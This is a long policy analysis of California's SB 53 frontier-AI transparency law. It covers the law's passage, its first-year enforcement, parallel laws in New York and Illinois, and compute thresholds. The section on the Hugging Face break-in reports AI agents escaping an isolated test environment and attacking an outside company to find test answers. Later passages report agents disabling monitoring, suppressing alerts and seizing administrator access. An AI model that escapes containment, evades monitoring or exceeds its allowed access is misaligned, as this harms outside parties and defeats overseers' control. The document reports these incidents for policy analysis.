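| July 9, 2025 | Wiener announces the expansion of SB 53 into a transparency law | 22 |
| September 5, 2025 | The Assembly makes its last major amendments | 58 |
| September 12, 2025 | The Assembly passes the bill, 45 to 7 | 7 |
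| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs it | 17 |
| January 1, 2026 | The duties become applicable | 94 |

Before July, the bill was a much smaller measure that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the new duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The Senate had already passed the smaller bill 37 to 0 in May, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the transparency rules, and the Assembly's vote is better evidence.

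Expanding an existing bill saved time because the Senate had already passed it. The duties began 176 days after the announcement, less than a third of the time the EU took to get from its political deal to the start of its duty to notify.

### What lawmakers dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and to be able to shut their models down. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess its risks and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) adds that the bill would have imposed duties on companies supplying the computing power.

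Of these requirements, SB 53 includes only a lighter version of the protocols, the published frameworks. It still relies on a fixed compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 shared MIRI's worry that such a threshold would miss smaller, more efficient models, and also expected it to eventually cover routine development. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates each year, but only the Legislature can make them.

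Lawmakers narrowed the bill again between July and September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its September analysis and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
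- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, where the July bill would have required them to be public;
- took away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers.

The same committee had proposed the audits and the $100 million threshold only in July. The changes came so fast that the Senate's floor analysis still quoted a statement from Wiener's office about the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, a power the amendments had just removed.

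Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee's own explanation supports this, though some of the "opposition concerns" may have been reasonable. For instance, a $10 million penalty for a minor paperwork error would have been hard to defend.

### Whether narrowing the bill bought speed

The organized opponents did not formally drop their objections after the cuts. In July the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. In September the committee still listed the first two as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet as asking for amendments. It warned that some groups may not have had time to reconsider, since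 the new text had appeared only late the previous week. Anthropic supported the bill, along with labor unions, AI safety groups and the University of California.

Governor Newsom signed the narrower bill. He had vetoed SB 1047 after the Legislature passed it, so votes were not the main obstacle. A second veto would have delayed any new law to the 2026 session and its requirements to January 2027 at the earliest, unless lawmakers had passed it as an urgency measure. Replacing SB 1047's controls with disclosure therefore probably saved at least a year. Newsom's views later changed, however. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety rules.

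The September cuts may not have saved any time. Audits starting in 2030 would not have delayed anything in 2026, and a higher penalty would have required no preparation. The law's start date was set by California's default rule that most new statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year. The cuts made the law faster only if Newsom would have vetoed the July version, and the public record doesn't show whether he would have.

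The law's simplicity also saved time after it was signed. California did not have to write a code of practice or appoint a board. The Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so many of them only had to revise an existing document. A ban on unreasonably risky releases would have required someone to decide what counts as unreasonable, which could easily have taken longer than 94 days.

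### The state's reporting channels

SB 53 required Cal OES to create a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for large developers to submit internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal that accepts both. The portal was open by May 2026, but the page gives no opening date, so it may have been ready on January 1 or some months later. The law set no separate deadline for Cal OES.

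Cal OES had little time to prepare for incident reports. The July bill would have sent them to the Attorney General, and the September 5 amendments redirected them to Cal OES 118 days before the duties began. The Senate's floor analysis includes no cost estimate for Cal OES. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, had estimated costs of $1.1 million for the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, enough for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not do the work without new money. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, so part of the expected workload moved to Cal OES, which had no published budget for it.

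Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state enforced it and what resources the agencies received. Incident reporting was also new to most of the industry. Bommasani's Stanford group had recently studied 13 companies and found that only three reported incidents regularly.

Cal OES may eventually receive fewer reports because it can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident rules. A developer that follows those rules then complies with California's, even if the federal rules don't require any report to California.

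The duties that start in 2027 fall on the state. From January 1, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both offices must combine the information and remove names. With so few companies above the threshold, they may have little to publish beyond a count. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by the same date.

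### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws based largely on California's, and both start with the same threshold of more than 10^26 operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, because the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue line for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*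 (2026) reports that the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if life is at imminent risk, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

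*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description fits SB 53, but Illinois's audits go beyond it. AEI also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to safety commitments. In California, it does so only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

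## What SB 53 produced in its first year

SB 53's duties took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026. By December the law had led to at least one new safety framework, a public dispute over whether OpenAI was following it, and an unknown number of confidential reports to the state. But according to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the year's best-known AI incident, in which its agents broke into another company's computers. California's Attorney General used subpoenas to investigate that incident and many similar ones, then sued OpenAI under older laws.

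### Who had a framework in January

A large developer must publish its framework on its own website but does not have to file it with the state, so there appears to be no official list of who had one on January 1. Most of the biggest developers probably did, since they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. But according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient reporting. A framework written before the law could also leave out some of the ten subjects SB 53 requires, so a developer that had one in January did not necessarily comply.

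OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires, until May 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. That was at least four months after the requirement took effect. Until then, OpenAI was probably relying on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53. It first published this internal safety policy in 2023 and still uses it to rate how dangerous a model's abilities are. The company told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet specific regulatory requirements.

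The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI's older document contains no assessment of "loss of control", one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. If that is right, and no other published document covered that risk, OpenAI spent the first months of 2026 without a complete framework. California has not announced any action over this.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its argument, as Forlini reports it, runs as follows:

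1. SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own safety rules but requires it to follow them.
2. OpenAI's framework promises to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
3. It also promises to place the model in a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier requires particular safeguards.
4. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models mention no tiers.
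5. OpenAI therefore broke its own framework with each release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber abilities.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because a reader who knows that Astra can carry out advanced attacks by itself would learn little more from a tier number. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework apparently has no equivalent rating. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers internally and did not have to publish them. But SB 53 also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so keeping the loss-of-control results private would create a different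 legal problem.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations. At $1 million per violation, it would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers counted separately. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General has not announced a penalty against OpenAI under SB 53, and no court is known to have ruled on the allegation.

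*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This case came to light much as the paper predicted, when a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, compared OpenAI's published framework with its system cards and took the result to a magazine. That is some evidence that disclosure works, since without the framework there would have been no promise to check. But disclosure only works this way for promises that outsiders can check. If OpenAI had written that it would "consider" loss of control where appropriate, the Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for complaint.

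### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), AI agents running on those models got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

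The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The wording of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" explains most of this conclusion.

| Kind of incident | Statutory test | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No known theft or change of OpenAI's weights, and no known injuries |
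| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A cyberattack, but far too little damage |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
| Deception | A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

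The break-in comes close to meeting the law's catastrophe test in every respect except size. Models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists exclusions for information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. None of these seems to apply. But access to five datasets is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those numbers would have no purpose if any harm from an attack of this type counted.

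OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it did not have to report the incident under the loss-of-control category because nobody is known to have been hurt. Most people would expect that category to cover the case.

The deception test is harder to apply, and summaries of the law can easily miss it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), for example, lists only the other three kinds of incident. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them. Whether they did so by deception is less clear, since a program can exploit a flaw in a barrier without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because its evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would deceive their developer. The last part of the test, materially increased catastrophic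 risk, is a matter of judgment. The state's reading is therefore reasonable, though a lawyer could have argued the opposite.

Another incident looks closer to meeting the deception test. In early October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported discovering that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were in internal use, the exception for tests may not apply. If they used deception and catastrophic risk had materially increased, OpenAI had 15 days from the discovery to inform Cal OES. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it did.

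### Whether the definition is too narrow

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was a mistake to leave such incidents out. He told Pho that Governor Newsom should have gone with the original draft, apparently meaning SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom himself had called SB 53 a bill that "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The veto only partly explains the omission. The Assembly narrowed SB 53's own list of reportable incidents in September 2025, before the bill reached the governor, and the bill went ahead with that change.

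A narrow definition has advantages. AI models often misbehave in tests, and developers run tests partly to find misbehavior. If a developer had to report every case, it might test less thoroughly, and the state might receive more reports than it could read. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy groups, cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. A definition based on death or injury is also easy to apply within 15 days, whereas a company could debate for weeks whether an agent had been out of control.

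These are good reasons to leave out minor events that stay inside a test environment. They are much weaker when an agent attacks an outside organization, because such attacks harm someone outside the company and are easier to identify.

The 2026 record also weakens the idea that companies will disclose serious incidents without a legal requirement. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 did not require it to. But it later acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to the state's complaint, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Some of the more than 50 undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell.

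A broader duty would not have given the state early warning of the July attack, because the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not know about this one until Hugging Face called. But officials could have learned about the smaller escapes before the attack. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

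European law gave a different result for the same attack. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be.

### How California responded

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI announced the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 31 |
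| By September 18 | Newsom orders agencies to develop AI safety rules | 59 |
| September 30 | The Attorney General serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 71 |
| November 12 | Four advocacy groups sue five developers | 114 |
| November 16 | The Attorney General sues OpenAI | 118 |
| November 18 | The state publishes recommendations for a stronger law | 120 |

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August it became the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

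OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was also fairly narrow. It covered conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack and probably another case in the advocacy groups' complaint, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. It would not include a false report that, according to the same complaint, an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the report involved no confidential information. The definition would also leave out agents that take over the developer's own systems, because the developer is not a third party. California's complaint says OpenAI's agents did this and obtained administrator-level access.

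OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that it also wanted to protect its lead, since it could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than smaller competitors. Both motives could be genuine. OpenAI has said its own improvements required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. The concern about smaller competitors matters less if the stricter duties apply only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

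Other states also had to ask OpenAI for information. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an account of the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

Kuang reports that Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and directed agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Lawmakers had removed mandatory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. The new laws should make auditors easier to find, though the governor's office does not mention any duty for developers to hire one.

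The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's report proposes to:

- have the state set baseline safety standards, where SB 53 lets companies write their own;
- require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
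- require verified plans for shutting models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Independent testing during training would matter most for early warning, which SB 53 does not provide. Outside testers would have to know that a run exists before they could examine the model, so this proposal could give California something like the early notice that the federal draft and the EU's Article 52 called for. Whether the state itself would receive that information would depend on the proposal's details.

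None of this is law yet. A bill passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless lawmakers treated it as urgent. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor would decide whether to sign it.

### The lawsuit and its legal basis

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

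The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it did not provide. In the nuisance claim, he alleges that its experiments endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

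Some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. For example, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 allows a penalty when a large developer departs from its published framework. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices in general. But Bonta is seeking the older law's penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, not the SB 53 penalty of up to $1 million.

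The likely reason is that the older laws offer more useful remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fine itself could be small. If a court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The penalty could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer. A claim under SB 53 for failing to report the Hugging Face attack would also have been awkward after the state had said the attack was not reportable.

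The advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can enforce it, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

Even with a subpoena, California had trouble getting details. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. The court has yet to resolve the dispute. Still, OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is probably the most valuable information that California is publicly known to have obtained from a developer in 2026, and it came from an investigation rather than from SB 53's reporting rules.

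### Verification and the confidential reports

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study gives a more hopeful view of the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. They call it "a critical first step" and say California still has to decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks, and which incident reports need attention first.

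In 2026, OpenAI's detailed framework gave the Midas Project something specific to check, but it also exposed the company to an accusation it would have avoided with a vaguer document. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow enough that officials do not yet have much trouble sorting serious reports from minor ones. That would change if the state broadened the definition as its November report recommends, because officials would then have to pick out an incident like the Hugging Face attack from among many harmless test failures.

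Carnegie's study and the law's critics disagree most about verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, though they also say California needs more capacity to evaluate models. ARI says SB 53 provides no systematic check. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), written in the law's first weeks, describes the law as providing "disclosure of intentions". So far the critics have the better case. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but SB 53 has no routine inspections or audits, and there is no public record of the state testing a developer's claims under it.

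One member of the study's writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. The contributors' knowledge of these institutions probably makes the advice more practical, though readers may want to keep the two company connections in mind.

Cal OES has published no figures on the reports it has received. Large developers' internal-use summaries probably arrive more regularly than incident reports, because developers send them whether or not anything went wrong. If the five companies in the advocacy groups' suit all count as large developers and reported at the end of each quarter, Cal OES would have received about 15 summaries by October. The actual number could be lower, since the quarterly schedule is only a default.

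The first official figures are due in 2027, when Cal OES must send its first annual report on critical safety incidents to the Legislature and the governor. The law does not require that report to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many were submitted.

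## How many models the thresholds covered as the rules came in

The compute thresholds stayed the same while officials drafted the rules, but the largest training runs for language models grew about fivefold a year, according to the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Delays therefore increased the number of models a rule covered when it took effect. When President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, one publicly known model had reached 10^25 operations and none had reached 10^26. By August 2025, when the EU's duty to notify began, at least 34 models had reached 10^25 and at least two had reached 10^26.

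### Counts at four dates

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list ends in mid-2025. The counts below are based on the models' announcement dates and include one addition to the list, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

| Date | At or above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 (Biden signs the order) | 1 | 0 |
| September 11, 2024 (BIS publishes its draft rule) | 17 to 19 | 0 |
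| August 2, 2025 (the EU duty begins) | At least 34 | 2 to 4 |
| December 2026 (forecasts) | About 60 | About 30 |

The count for September 2024 is a range because two models can be dated in more than one way. OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024 but released it in December, and ByteDance kept updating Doubao-pro under the same name.

The last row is much less certain than the others. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The figure of 60 assumes that developers kept announcing models above 10^25 at the previous year's pace, about three every two months. Readers can check both forecasts against Epoch AI's full database, which was last updated on November 24, 2026.

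The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so an authority receiving notices would mostly have dealt with the same few companies. The legal count would be a little lower than Epoch AI's, because the European Commission treats everything built from one large pre-training run as a single model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, but they may share a base with an earlier model.

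### What the delays let through

BIS correctly wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In the Federal Register, it cited a public study, Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, to support this rather than the survey answers, which it had to keep confidential.

The statement was out of date within about five months. In February 2025, about a month after President Trump revoked the order, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. Training must have begun before the revocation, because the estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations would take 133 days on a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their peak, or 67 days on a cluster twice as large.

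A quarterly rule in force by October 15, 2024 would probably have covered this run, since the notice due that day included plans up to the following April. But the rule was still a draft, and comments on it had closed only four days earlier. The first known run above the American threshold therefore took place with no ongoing duty to report it. BIS could have learned of it only if xAI had received the January survey and had already planned the run.

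The BIS statement is still true of AI models as a whole, because most are small, but probably not of the most capable ones, which were the reason for the rule.

Four models had reached 10^25 operations when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and about 30 more did so before the reporting duty began. Those already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. This transitional period covers nearly every model on Epoch AI's list, though some of the Chinese models and Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth may never have been on the EU market. An authority that wanted a complete register of large models would have to wait two years after the duty began.

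California's SB 53 took effect later still, at the start of 2026, by which time Epoch AI projected there would be about 10 models above 10^26. Less went uncovered, however, because the law applies to developers, and a company that had already trained such a model was covered from the first day.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the running time, anyone can calculate the total. Nine of the 33 estimates carry the label "high-precision", and most of those rest on such figures. Another 14 are "low-precision". For many of these, Epoch AI works backwards from test results:

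1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score.
3. It reads off the compute that the undisclosed model's score would imply.
4. It takes the median across the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known figures one at a time and estimating each one. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high.

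Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so an error of that size could put some of them below the EU line. Epoch AI names 22 other models that it thinks are below the line but that could be above it. The true number above the line in mid-2025 could have been anywhere from about 20 to 55.

The remaining ten estimates are "speculative". Sora is the only one of these models announced by September 11, 2024, and the other nine are among the 14 announced afterwards. This is partly because the benchmark method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1, which score better partly by computing for longer when they answer. For these, Epoch AI relies on what it knows about the developer's chips and on the likely base model. It compares video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 operations to train. Users preferred Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, so Veo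 2 probably took more.

The other cause is that companies disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the illustrative cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at $200 million and the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, so at the same price per operation GPT-4.5 would have taken 2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The count for August 2025 therefore ranges from two to four, because Grok-3 and Grok 4 are fairly certain to be above the threshold, while GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side.

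By September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, 14 months after its release. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, but it is hard to believe that nobody passed Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. The European Commission should have better numbers, at least for newer models, because a notice must state the estimated compute. California's officials may not, since SB 53 does not require developers to report it.

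### Why the total says less about ability

Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025. GPT-5 was slightly more capable, scoring 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4 on an index of many benchmarks published in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but a 10^26 rule would probably have covered only Grok 4. Grok 4 took about five times as much compute as the American threshold, while GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 on the list. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's total, so it could have been over the threshold, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

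Four changes have loosened the link between training compute and ability.

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, which was MIRI's main worry about the BIS draft. Finding those methods takes experiments that also use compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. The thresholds generally don't count such experiments, so a model's total omits some of the compute that went into improving it.

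Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards. New reinforcement learning techniques for training reasoning models then made the later stage far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, they cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million and get the same performance. At Grok 4's price per operation, that would reduce the total from about 2 × 10^26 operations, above the American threshold, to 2.2 × 10^25, below it. All three legal definitions count reinforcement learning, but it adds only 2 × 10^24 operations here, and a count of operations doesn't reflect that each one improves performance more than the pre-training it replaces.

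A model can use more computation when it answers by first writing out long intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues report that this produced particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. None of the three definitions counts this computation, because the model isn't learning while it answers. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a customer who pays for more computation, even though its training total hasn't changed.

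A small "student" model can acquire much of a larger "teacher" model's skill by training on text the teacher generated. The student's compute total includes its own training but not the far larger run that produced the teacher.

| Source of ability | US draft rule | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient methods | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | Counted, but unclear whether separate stages add up | Counted and added | Counted and added |
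| Computation when answering users | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Another model's outputs | Student's training counted; no rule on generating the data | Student's training and generation of private data counted; teacher's training excluded | Student's training counted; no rule on generating the data |

The American draft is the least clear on reinforcement learning. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and required notice of "any" run above 10^26 operations. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had done two runs, each below the threshold. BIS could have settled this in a final rule.

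Epoch AI expected compute to become a better guide again, at least for a while, though this is uncertain. Developers had been increasing reinforcement learning compute by as much as ten times every four months, a pace they could not sustain for long once reinforcement learning made up a large part of total compute. Further progress would then require bigger runs, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

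Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, also thinks that the rapid growth in reinforcement learning will soon become impractical, but draws a different conclusion. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time would typically take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Most further gains from this approach would therefore have to come from longer answers, which no threshold counts. Both forecasts could be right, in which case the laws would cover the leading models, but compute totals would still be a poor way to rank them.

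### Who can move a threshold

The 2023 order left updates to the Secretary of Commerce, who only had to consult other departments. This was the quickest of the three procedures, and it ended with the order. BIS used it only for its unfinished proposal to change the definition of a cluster. BIS also told small businesses that future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", which suggests it expected to raise the threshold.

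In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. If the objection period ran the full six months, the compute used in the largest runs would roughly double in that time at Epoch AI's growth rate, not counting the time needed to draft the act.

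California's procedure is the slowest because the Department of Technology can only "offer guidance to the Legislature", in the words of an analysis for the California State Assembly, and lawmakers then have to pass a bill. If the department recommended a new threshold on January 1, 2027 and lawmakers enacted it that year, it would normally apply from January 2028, and the largest runs could grow fivefold during that year.

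As of early December 2026, none of the three compute thresholds appears to have changed, and New York and Illinois have copied the 10^26 figure.

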